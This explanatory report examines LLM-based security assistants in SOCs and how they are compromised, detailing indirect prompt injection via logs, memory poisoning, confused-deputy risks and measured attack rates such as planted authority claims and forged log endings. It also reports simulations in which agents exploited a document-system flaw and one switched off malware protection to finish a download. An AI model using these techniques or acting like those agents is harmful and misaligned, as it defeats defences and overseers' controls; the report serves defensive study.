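# Compromised AI security assistants: false information, disrupted defences and automated attacks

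## What a conversational security assistant does and what it can control

A security assistant is a system built on a large language model that answers questions about computer security, analyses security data or acts through security tools. Organisations buy them because their monitoring systems raise more warnings than their staff can read. By the end of 2026, Microsoft, Google, Elastic and CrowdStrike were all offering them. The access that makes an assistant useful to defenders would be just as useful to an attacker. An assistant is compromised if its answers or actions serve an attacker, even if nobody broke into the software. The damage it can do depends on what it reads, who believes it and which settings it can change.

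### From telemetry to alert

The typical user works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The team relies on telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and request traces that systems produce as they run, including records of individual logins, program starts and network connections. There is far too much telemetry to read directly, so a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs, checks them against detection rules and raises an alert when something matches.

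An alert flags an event that may be an attack. A login from an unfamiliar country, for example, may come from a thief with a stolen password or from an employee on holiday. In a first check called triage, an analyst finds out which, partly by comparing the event with threat intelligence (shared reports of hostile addresses, files and methods). The analyst closes the alert if the event was harmless (a false positive), and somebody investigates further if the attack is real (a true positive).

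The security team at Elastic, a maker of search and security software, estimates that a manual investigation takes 30 minutes, and it handles tens of thousands of alerts a month. Investigating even ten thousand by hand would take 5,000 hours, the full working time of about thirty people. According to Microsoft's documentation for its own triage product, the usual result is that analysts spend their days filtering noise while dangerous activity is missed or has to wait.

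A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Its input is one long passage containing its instructions, the user's question and any material supplied with them. The model cannot look up a log or block an address by itself. To do either, it needs a tool call, in which the model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. An assistant that chooses its own steps in this way is called an agent. It can do only what the tools that the surrounding software will run for it allow. The log entries it reads, some of which record an attacker's activity, reach the model in the same form as its instructions.

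### Cyber Sentinel

Kaheh, Khosh Kholgh and Kostakos, at the University of Oulu in Finland, described an early assistant of this kind in *Cyber Sentinel* (September 2023). The assistant is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The design has four parts. A database stores threat intelligence and is continuously updated from five feeds. The SIEM is Wazuh, an open-source product with a central manager and a small program on every monitored machine. These programs report events to the manager and can change the machine's firewall on the manager's command. The language model is GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest at the time. The conversational agent connects the other three parts to the user.

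In one of the paper's examples, an analyst asks the system to block every internet address reported today. The software first has GPT-4 classify the message as small talk, a general security question, a database query or an action. A second call to GPT-4 breaks the request into steps, here a search followed by a block, and works out which dates "today" covers. For each step, the software then calls GPT-4 again to fill in named fields: the intent, the type of item (such as an address or a file's fingerprint), its value, the start and end dates, and the quantity. If a required field is still empty, the system asks the analyst for it. Otherwise, the software searches the threat database, sends the block request to Wazuh and reports the result.

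In the flow that Kaheh and colleagues describe, the system returns to the analyst only for a missing detail, so nobody checks the list of addresses between the search and the block. The analyst has approved only a sentence, and the day's threat feeds determine which addresses the system blocks.

The system recognises four intents: status, search, block and unblock. Status and search only read data, while block and unblock change the organisation's defences. Analysts can block or unblock single IP addresses, ranges of IP addresses, email addresses, web links, file fingerprints and network ports. One sample request blocks a range of 65,536 addresses in a single sentence. Analysts can also use the conversation to add items to a blacklist, and Wazuh then checks all network traffic against it.

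Kaheh and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and report no measurements of how well it worked, so their claims about faster detection and response are best read as hopes. They don't report how often GPT-4 mistook one intent for another or how many blocks were wrong, and they don't compare the system with an analyst working unaided. They concede that the effectiveness of such a system in real operations is hard to gauge.

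The paper warns that someone who compromised or manipulated an agent like Cyber Sentinel could use it to "disseminate false information, disrupt in-place security measures, or even automate cyberattacks". An analyst who asks whether an address is hostile could get a wrong answer and act on it. The attacker could also disrupt defences without deceiving an analyst, because the assistant itself can unblock a hostile address or block a legitimate one. Cyber Sentinel is less suited to automating attacks, because none of its four intents carries them out, although a block aimed at the organisation's own servers would cut them off. The paper does list automated penetration testing, in which an organisation commissions trial attacks on its own systems, as a direction for later work.

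Kaheh and colleagues do not support their warning with an experiment. They point out that jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its makers meant it to refuse, are growing more sophisticated, and they recommend strict access controls, authentication and continuous monitoring. Access controls and authentication keep strangers from using the assistant, but they do much less against an attacker who never logs in and only plants text where the assistant will read it.

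### The assistants of 2026

Three years later, commercial products do what Cyber Sentinel sketched and much more. Most of what outsiders know about these products comes from their makers, whose documentation is reliable about the permissions a product needs but not about how often it makes mistakes.

The simplest kind of assistant reads logs and answers questions about them. With Elastic's AI Assistant, an analyst can ask in plain language for every attempt to gain higher privileges on the company's Macs in the past day, or for a summary of failed logins on one machine. Log-reading agents can also pass their findings to other software. In the system that Elastic's security team built for itself, separate specialised agents examine Macs, Windows machines and Amazon cloud records, and each writes its findings into a shared case file. They are instructed not to judge whether the activity was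 malicious, so that one agent's interpretation does not influence the final verdict. These agents don't change any defences, but their errors can still affect the verdict. The agent that delivers it can consult only the case file and Elastic's published threat research, so it can correct an error in the file only by using the other entries.

Triage agents can also change the status of an alert. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. To triage reports of suspicious email, it needs permission to read security data and message content, and to "manage" alerts. It runs under its own identity or under a user account that an administrator connects to it. If it runs under a user account, it inherits all of that account's permissions. The agent resolves an alert by itself if it classifies it as a false positive, but leaves the incident open for an analyst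 if it finds a true positive.

In a preview release, the agent can triage cloud alerts about possible disabling of security tools and possible tampering with logs. Such alerts help a SOC notice that somebody is disabling its defences. Analysts with the right permissions can also store lessons from earlier email cases in the agent's memory, and the agent applies them to similar cases later. Microsoft acknowledges that a malicious or mistaken lesson could poison this memory, and leaves it to the customer's administrator to decide who may add to it.

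Google's equivalent, the Triage Agent, reads a wider range of logs. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists dozens of log types covered by default, from Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Okta and many others. The agent searches those logs, checks addresses and files against Google's threat intelligence, and reconstructs which program started which. It then gives a verdict with a confidence level and suggests further investigation. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average, and the agent stops early if its first look suggests low risk. By Google's own count, published in June 2026 and reported by TechInformed, the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts.

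Elastic's team runs plain database queries before any model. For alerts tied to an internet address, up to 16 fixed queries check whether the address belongs to known company equipment, and a match closes the alert. Elastic does this partly for cost and partly for safety, since queries are not subject to the model failures it lists, which are invented facts, inconsistent reasoning and prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model). The remaining alerts go through searches of more than 20 further data sources and then to a triage agent. If that agent returns "false positive" with high confidence, the software closes the alert, typically within a minute and before any person has seen it.

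Response products act on computers and accounts. A model can determine these actions without carrying them out, which can hide how much power it has. Google's triage agent only issues verdicts on alerts, but Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows how a customer can place it in a playbook, a prepared sequence of automatic steps, and let its verdict determine which steps run next. In the worked example, a true positive verdict leads to steps such as isolating a machine or blocking a user, which can take an employee offline. A false positive verdict closes the alert if the agent's confidence is high and sends it to an analyst if not.

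Microsoft sells its response agents under the name Perception. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 18 November that four of its "blue team" agents and a Recon Agent had become generally available. Security teams use blue for defenders and red for simulated attackers, and Microsoft adds green for agents that repair and harden systems. Microsoft describes Security Copilot, its older chat product, as "AI that assists" and Perception as "AI that acts". Perception can contain a threat or tighten a defence through the company's other security products, and its red agents simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Cyber Sentinel had nothing comparable. Such agents make automated attacks, the third harm in the 2023 warning, easy to imagine.

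Other assistants prepare changes but do not make them. Microsoft says that one of the first six agents for Security Copilot assembles the patches a customer needs without installing them, and another drafts changes to the rules about who may log in and under what conditions. Code review assistants work the same way. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes a product, in public beta for business customers, that reads whole codebases, looks for vulnerabilities that span several files, suggests patches and tracks each finding until someone fixes it. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, it promised that the tool would apply nothing without human approval. Such assistants change nothing directly, but they read an organisation's most sensitive material, including a list of its unrepaired weaknesses.

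### Four levels of authority

Comparing such different products requires a common scale. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, describe autonomy as a ladder and define each rung *k* by three sets:

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ^read, *T*ₖ^write, *G*ₖ)

The first set contains tools that only retrieve information, and the second contains tools that can change something. *G* is the set of gates the agent cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. The survey also separates the ability to draft a change from the ability to execute it. Four authority levels capture the differences that matter for security assistants.

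| Authority level | What the assistant may do | An example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search, summarise and explain; it has no tool that changes anything | Elastic's AI Assistant answering a question about logins |
| Recommend | Propose or draft a specific change, which a person must then carry out by other means | Microsoft's agent that assembles patches |
| Act after approval | Carry out a change itself, once a person has approved that change | Elastic's AlertZero in Manual mode |
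| Act alone | Carry out a change with no prior approval; people review it later, if at all | Elastic's AlertZero in Supervised mode, for selected actions |

Makers' own labels do not fit this scale neatly. AlertZero, a set of background agents that Elastic announced in November 2026, proposes actions such as closing an alert or isolating a machine. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists its three settings. In Manual and Assisted modes, an analyst must approve changes. In Supervised mode, agents act first and analysts review the results, although the name sounds the most cautious of the three. An approved action runs with the analyst's privileges and is logged as the analyst's decision, so anyone who later investigates a bad change will find the analyst's name on it.

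A single product can also have more than one authority level. Microsoft's triage agent acts alone when it finds a false positive and hands over to a person when it finds a true positive. CrowdStrike lets customers choose which steps run automatically and which wait for an analyst, so two organisations with the same software may have given it very different powers. In Google's playbooks, the level depends on the branches that the customer sets up around the verdict. It therefore makes sense to assign an authority level to the whole arrangement of model, tools and gates rather than to the model, as Bilal and colleagues do.

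Several makers require human approval only for actions they call critical or high-impact, which evidently don't include closing an alert. Microsoft argues that none of its six early agents does anything irreversible, since an analyst can easily change an alert's status back. The status can be reversed, but someone first has to suspect that the alert was wrongly closed, and agents close alerts so that people don't have to look at them.

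Assistants at the top level are already on the market. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint released an agent designed to autonomously contain high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Research has not kept up with such products. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to the end of August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for assistants that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or run without human involvement.

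## How an assistant comes to work for an attacker

An assistant is compromised only if its answers or actions serve an attacker because somebody arranged for them to. That person may have influenced the material the assistant reads, its stored knowledge, the account it runs under, its software or the requests it receives. This definition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as a triage agent closing a genuine alert in error, even when they help an intruder.

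### Five routes

Attackers can plant hostile text in the evidence an assistant examines without having an account or breaking in. A web server's log records the addresses that visitors request, and a login system's log records the user names that people try. An attacker can use either to write a message to a language model. Emails and proposed code changes can carry such messages too.

An attacker can poison the reference material or memory that an assistant consults, such as a threat feed, a handbook or a store of lessons from earlier cases. A single false entry can distort many later investigations. The security non-profit OWASP (2025) gives memory poisoning its own category in its list of risks for AI agents, because such poisoning "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction".

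An attacker with a stolen account or key can ask the assistant which machines are unpatched, or tell it to lift a block, just as the real user could. An organisation can also install an assistant whose software, model or plugin someone altered before it arrived. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the software-security vendor Cycode, cites the 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs. Finally, an authorised user may misuse an untampered assistant, which may work exactly as its makers intended while carrying out a request the user should not have made.

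*AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to April 2024, instead groups threats by where they arise, either inside a single agent or in its dealings with other agents, its memory and its environment. Its overview of the literature also identifies who is behind each threat, including malicious users, data providers, plugin providers and developers. In most of the papers in that overview, the assumed attacker is a malicious user. That emphasis is probably misplaced for security assistants, because their users are mostly employees, while some of their data comes from the people they are defending against.

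In any single case, a compromise can look just like an accidental error, because both leave a real attack marked harmless. If a triage agent accidentally misses one real attack in a hundred, an intruder has a 1% chance of being overlooked and no way to improve it. But an intruder who can trigger the miss can do so whenever it matters. The agent's overall accuracy will hardly change, because it will still judge thousands of other alerts correctly. A good score on ordinary alerts is therefore poor evidence of how easily an attacker can steer the agent.

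Agents also misbehave when there is no attacker. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 report from an AI security company, separates agents that an attacker exploits from agents that become threats on their own. OWASP also lists "rogue agents" separately. In one of Irregular's simulations, a user asked for a fact from a restricted company document, and one agent kept pressing another for results until the second exploited a flaw in the document system to retrieve the fact. Nobody had asked for a break-in or planted any text, so removing hostile text from the logs would not have stopped these agents. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, also began with agents under test. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) observed that in dozens of such breaches, agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set.

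### Indirect prompt injection

Hostile text in the evidence usually works by indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model will read in order to change what it says or does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they asked what would happen if the user were innocent and the attack came from a document. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that anyone trying to manipulate a model would type into it directly.

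The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and purpose-built test applications. The attacker puts text on a web page, in an email or in a code library. Later, a user asks the assistant an ordinary question, and the assistant retrieves the planted text, which enters the model's input alongside the question. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the page a user had open, and text on that page affected the model even when it was hidden from the user. The paper also warned that a model could copy planted text into its own memory, so that one contaminated document would keep affecting later conversations.

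Someone who plants text on a web page cannot be sure that the right person's assistant will retrieve it. Security monitoring removes that uncertainty. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a monitoring system records hostile requests by design, so one request can carry both the intrusion and the text meant to hide it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure of the kind SQL injection has. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a web form, for example in the name field, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the form entry separately,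 so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it takes in everything as one passage. Developers can label part of the passage as untrusted and train the model to treat it accordingly, but the label is also text, and training makes the model likely to follow it without guaranteeing that it will.

### The confused deputy

Planted text does harm mainly because the assistant has more power than the person who wrote the text. An assistant that acts on the text is a confused deputy, an older term for a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

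The name "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write files in a protected directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could also name a file in which they wanted the compiler to put debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

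Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. He couldn't find a faulty line of code, since the compiler wrote where its user asked, as it should, and the operating system correctly applied the compiler's permission. He argued for replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the problem its first formal definition, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input should not influence trusted results.

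A security assistant fits Hardy's description closely because it has authority from the organisation and takes in text from the analyst, the makers and the attacker. Tymshare could rewrite its compiler to keep the two kinds of authority apart, but a language model mixes all its input to generate its output. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable". He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, two commentators on AI software. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party.

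The rule is simple but very demanding in security work. An anonymous stranger on the internet has no right to close an alert, so the rule, applied strictly, would bar any agent that reads the text of a stranger's request from closing one. Several products on sale in 2026 are designed to read such requests and close alerts.

### Why a login does not help

Access controls and authentication, two of the remedies that Kaheh and colleagues proposed for Cyber Sentinel, can fall short. Suppose an attacker gets a false report naming an address that belongs to the company's payment provider into one of the open threat feeds that fill the system's database. The next morning, an analyst logs in and asks Cyber Sentinel to block everything reported that day.

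Authentication correctly confirms the analyst's identity, and access control correctly confirms that analysts may block addresses. Cyber Sentinel then sends the block to Wazuh, which accepts it because it comes from an approved system. Every check worked, but none covered where the address came from, and the company can no longer take payments. A stronger password or a second login step would have made no difference, because the attacker never logged in.

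The two remedies are still the right answer to a stolen account, and careful permissions limit what a disloyal employee can do through the assistant. But they don't detect a plugin that someone tampered with before installation, or stop hostile text that the assistant reads while working for a legitimate user. Monitoring, which Kaheh and colleagues also recommended, might reveal the bad block afterwards, if someone or something other than the assistant does the monitoring.

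### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting outsiders to exploit security assistants rests on three premises:

1. The assistant must read text that attackers can write.
2. The model does not reliably treat that text only as evidence.
3. People trust the assistant's output, or its tool calls carry authority.

If all three premises hold, an outsider can use the trust or the authority without having been given either. The conclusion is only that this can happen, not that most attempts succeed. Each premise is also open to a serious objection.

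A security assistant often has to read the attacker's words because they are the evidence. It can't judge a suspicious email without its contents, or review a proposed change without reading the code. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can remove most text supplied by outsiders in AIOps, the use of AI agents to find and repair faults in computer systems. Logs and measurements have a regular structure, and outsiders' text plays only a small part in diagnosing a typical fault. This seems right for repairing a slow database, but it is much less persuasive for security tasks like these, where an organisation can reduce the amount of hostile text that reaches the model but can't remove all of it.

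The objection to the second premise is that models have become good at resisting planted text. Crude attempts often fail. Pandey and Bhujang found that a blunt order to ignore the evidence never got a malicious log entry classified as benign, even by the small model they tested. The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Only 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models than these now exist.

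A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again. Someone writing into a company's logs also rarely sees the assistant's verdict, so they can't easily learn from failure, though they may be able to practise elsewhere.

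*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could get vulnerable code approved by practising on private copies of a project's AI reviewer. The researchers took 33 known security flaws that 20 software projects had already repaired, and wrote changes that undid the repairs. They submitted these changes to private copies of the projects' reviewers, which were built on Claude Code and CodeRabbit. With a neutral description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Descriptions made from fixed templates, such as claims that an expert had written the code, gave no lasting advantage and sometimes aroused suspicion. When a language model revised each description in response to the reviewer's objections, the reviewers eventually approved 32 of the 33. Each round of revision cost less than two dollars on average. The approvals did not always hold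 in repeat reviews of the same changes, where Claude Code approved 76% and CodeRabbit 66%. But an attacker needs only one approval, and can submit to the project's real reviewer only the version that has already passed on the private copy.

These descriptions gave false reasons rather than orders, and the reviewers accepted them. Pasquini and colleagues likewise plant a plausible but wrong explanation of a fault, along with a harmful remedy. A model could separate instructions from evidence perfectly and still be fooled by either attack. The second premise therefore needs to include a model's failure to be sceptical enough of an outsider's claims. People fall for false evidence too, and attackers were forging log entries before language models existed. But with an AI assistant, the attacker can practise on a copy of the model they intend to fool, which is difficult to do with a human analyst.

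The software around a model can present an attacker's text as the owner's instructions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on AI code reviewers in real, temporary projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The paper notes that leading models increasingly resist hostile text in the description of a change. But the reviewing software also loads settings files that are meant to come from the project's owners, and in the vulnerable setups it took such a file from an outsider's unapproved contribution. The model received the outsider's text labelled as the owner's instructions, so a model that obeyed its owner more reliably would have been more likely to follow it. Each of the four providers' tools was open to at least one serious attack in the configurations tested, although for Google's tool the researchers had changed a setting so that outside contributions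 could trigger a review with access to the project's secrets.

The third premise is the easiest to deny, because the organisation decides how far it holds. It can tell analysts to treat every answer as a lead to check, and it can withhold from the assistant any tools that make changes. Alexopoulos and colleagues accept that deceiving a reviewer weakens only one check where people and other tests also examine the code. Isbarov and colleagues accept that requiring a maintainer's approval before each review would stop all their attacks if the maintainer refused, but they add that refusing means going without the review and approving it restores the danger. Analysts who must check everything face a similar difficulty, since the more carefully they check the results, the less time the assistant saves them. OWASP lists cases in which confident explanations led operators to approve harmful actions.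 The premise is therefore true of many current deployments, but an organisation can choose differently for different tasks.

### What an attacker needs in three settings

The argument is general, but the access an attacker needs depends on what the assistant does. Researchers have described the attacker's position most carefully for log analysis, automated operations and code review.

| | Log analysis | Automated operations | Code review |
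|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Pandey and Bhujang | Pasquini and colleagues | Isbarov and colleagues; Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Where the attacker writes | Requests and login attempts that the defender logs | Requests that cause errors, which then appear in telemetry | Proposed changes, their descriptions and comments |
| Access needed | A public service to send traffic to; no credentials | A public interface; no special privileges | The ability to submit a contribution; no right to change the main code |
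| Knowledge needed | That a language model reads the logs at some stage | None beforehand; the attacker learns by probing | The project's public history and, for rehearsal, a copy of the reviewer |
| What the defender must do | Rely on the model's label, summary or advice | Let an agent recommend or make repairs | Rely on the automatic review, or let it start without approval |
| What the attacker wants | A real attack overlooked or played down | A "repair" that makes the system less secure | Approval of a dangerous change, or stolen credentials |

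None of these attackers needs an account inside the organisation. Attacks on log analysis require the least from the defender's system, because a misleading summary is enough and the assistant needs no tools. In automated operations, the attacker has to wait for the agent to start work or trigger an alert that starts it. Pasquini and colleagues assume in their main tests that the defender does not know about this kind of attack, which was reasonable for the first study of it but will become less so. They also tested existing prompt injection filters, and the attack got past them.

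Code review gives the attacker the most feedback, because open-source projects work in public, and the reviewer's comments may even help the attack. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) examines attackers who follow a reviewer's repair advice just closely enough to appear to have fixed a flaw, while leaving it exploitable. AI code review is also widespread. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues counted about 30,300 automation files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's review tool alone, though not all of them will have been set up in a vulnerable way.

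In other settings, the attacker needs more access to begin with. A 2026 talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia considered an AI agent that helps to investigate break-ins through Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many machines. In the talk's scenario, the attacker had already taken over one of the Windows computers under investigation. That is much harder than sending a web request, but investigation tools often run with elevated privileges, so an attacker who steers the agent may also gain more.

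### Telling the three harms apart

Kaheh and colleagues named three harms: false information, disrupted defences and automated attacks. The same planted text can lead to any of them, so it doesn't reliably show which one has occurred. A better test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the attacker's influence. If the difference is in what someone believes, the harm is false information. If a protection has changed, such as a firewall rule, an alert's status or a malware scanner, the harm is a weakened or disrupted defence. If someone has used the assistant's access to run a program, take data or stop a service, the harm is an attack. Some incidents cause more than one of these changes in turn, and each counts separately.

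The result of the test for a wrong verdict depends on how much authority the assistant has. Suppose planted text leads a model to call a break-in harmless. If an analyst reads that verdict and moves on, the attacker has changed a belief, but if an agent closes the alert on its own, the attacker has changed a defence, possibly without misleading anyone.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from the 2026 security conference DEF CON, lists four things an attacker can gain by writing into a company's logs: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls of the attacker's choosing. Decoy investigations belong with false information, since analysts chase something that is not there. Denial of analysis is a disrupted defence, because the assistant is part of the defences and has stopped working. Suppressed detections divide in the way just described. A tool call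 could belong under any heading, depending on its effect. For example, unblocking a hostile address weakens a defence, while copying out a customer database is an attack.

Code review cases can be hard to classify. When an AI reviewer praises a change that removes a safety check, and a maintainer reads the praise and accepts the change, the immediate harm is a false belief. The accepted change also weakens the software's defences. Somebody may exploit the hole months later, but that attack would not use the assistant's access, so it does not belong under the third heading. The AI Now Institute, a research group, demonstrated a more direct case in July 2026. In its *Exploit Brief*, an assistant asked to check a code library for security problems ran the attacker's program on the machine where it was working. The assistant had also wrongly judged the program safe, but the case counts as an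 attack because an outsider's code was running.

One of Irregular's simulations is hard to classify even by route. Someone used a company's chat system to ask its agent, which stored files on a backup server, to download a file that was in fact malware. The server's malware protection blocked the download. In some runs the agent kept trying, and in one it switched off the protection and completed the download. The person asking might have been an intruder using a stolen account or a disloyal employee, which are two different routes. The person had not told the agent to disable anything, so the case is also partly the kind of misbehaviour that needs no attacker. The harms are easier to separate. Switching off the protection disrupted a defence, and putting malware on the server was an attack, carried out with access that the person in the chat did not have.

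## False information from the assistant

An assistant that can only read logs and answer questions can still do harm, because people act on its answers. It may call a real attack harmless, so nobody investigates. It may report an attack that never happened, and analysts lose hours looking for it. It may describe a real attack but identify the wrong machine, so the team disconnects a healthy computer while the intruder stays active on another. Or it may give harmful advice, such as telling someone to follow a link to a page that steals passwords.

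*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for digital forensics, the examination of seized computers and phones. A suspect may want to suppress true evidence, create false evidence, shift the blame to someone else or discredit the evidence as a whole. In one demonstration, a note planted on a disk led an AI agent to record on the examiner's computer that the disk was corrupted and its contents unreliable.

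Breitinger and colleagues point out that the same planted sentence can work as a false claim or as an instruction. A human examiner who finds a note calling a file irrelevant will treat the note as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an instruction to leave the file out. A filter that looks for instructions will not flag a false claim.

### A real attack called harmless

Most of the measurements concern attacks that the assistant plays down. Pandey and Bhujang tested how this depends on the wording of the planted text and on the assistant's task. They generated artificial log entries, using field names and attack types from two public datasets. Each condition had 80 harmless entries and 120 that recorded an attack, such as a run of logins with stolen passwords or an attempt to slip commands into a database. The researchers planted text in every malicious entry, in a field that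 an outsider can write to.

The analyst was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text was either a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, a false claim of authority from the security team, a forged structure that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict, or an order made to look like encoded data. With three tasks, four kinds of text and four levels of defence, there were 48 conditions. These are the success rates without defences:

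| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Summary corrupted | Unsafe advice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column of figures shows the suppression rate, the share of malicious events that the assistant labels benign. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the main figures have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 34% and 39% may be due to chance, but the difference between 68% and 17% is not.

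Pandey and Bhujang report no separate run without planted text, but the two conditions with zeros in the first column partly make up for that. GPT-4o-mini labelled none of their 240 malicious entries benign, so it could evidently recognise these attacks. The false claim therefore caused nearly all of the 68%.

Pandey and Bhujang think GPT-4o-mini still detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight because someone senior had apparently approved the activity. Human analysts do the same, often rightly, because security teams run approved tests that look like attacks. An analyst can ask a colleague whether a test is under way, but GPT-4o-mini had only the log entry.

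Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulated analyst, calibrated to earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that a blunt order would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but the order never worked on the real model. This shows how quickly such findings age, and their own results could date just as quickly. The four levels of defence they tried lowered the average success rate of attacks, but not to zero.

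### Summaries that never say "benign"

The forged structure corrupted about 115 of 120 summaries (an injection success rate of 96%) but produced no benign labels (a suppression rate of zero). The corrupted summaries left out the attack, understated it or concluded that nobody needed to act.

Summarising a log entry requires a model to choose which facts to mention, how prominently to place them and how much doubt to express, whereas labelling it requires answering only one question, which a clear sign of an attack can settle. A forged ending with a ready-made conclusion can influence all of the choices in a summary, which can then mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, if a log records an attempt to break into a database through a web form, a summary that mentions only "several web requests from one address" is accurate but leaves out the attack.

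A monitoring tool that searched the assistant's output for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. Someone has to compare the summary with the log to find them, even though the summary was meant to make that work unnecessary.

The 96% is also less exact than the 68%, because judging whether a description is too soft is partly subjective, while checking whether a label is "benign" is not. The paper's one example of a corrupted summary includes the statement that the traffic "has been classified as benign", although the reported suppression rate for that kind of attack is zero at every level of defence. Presumably the suppression count covered only formal verdicts.

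### Tests on newer models

Results from one small 2024 model are weak evidence about the products on sale at the end of 2026. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two newer Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in November 2026. The test simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, with 26 types of attack among the ordinary activity. The models had to decide which alerts to close and were instructed to treat every field as untrusted data.

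Fixed instructions in the logs led Flash-Lite to close only one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale had more success when another model wrote plausible cover stories into the fields that an attacker controls, for example that the activity was approved maintenance. If the triage model kept the alert open, the attacking model tried a new story.

The success rates leave out attacks that the triage model had already closed by mistake. On the first attempt, cover stories got 22% of the remaining attacks past Flash-Lite and 17% past Gemini 4. Within eight attempts, the figure for Flash-Lite rose to 56%. Gemini 4 faced at most four attempts, and no further attacks got through after the first. The first-attempt rate is the better guide to attacks through logs, where outsiders rarely learn the verdict. Gemini 4's 17% is four cases out of 24, and some of those may be due to chance, because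 the model does not always give the same verdict on the same input.

Both models also dismissed many attacks even when no text had been planted. In one two-day simulation, earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks. Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of them (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). They also removed about 90% of the false alarms, so a busy team might well consider them a success.

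Agents that look for their own evidence make similar mistakes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, including 225 from a staged attack. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because they had searched for related activity and found none. The researchers then built a system in which one agent challenges another's proposed verdict and a third decides between them. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Nearly all of the attack alerts came from scanning a website for weaknesses, so most of the dismissed alerts did not involve a break-in.

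*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports far better results. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96. But the models received the relevant network recording with each alert. An assistant's accuracy when given the right evidence is a poor predictor of its accuracy when it has to find that evidence itself.

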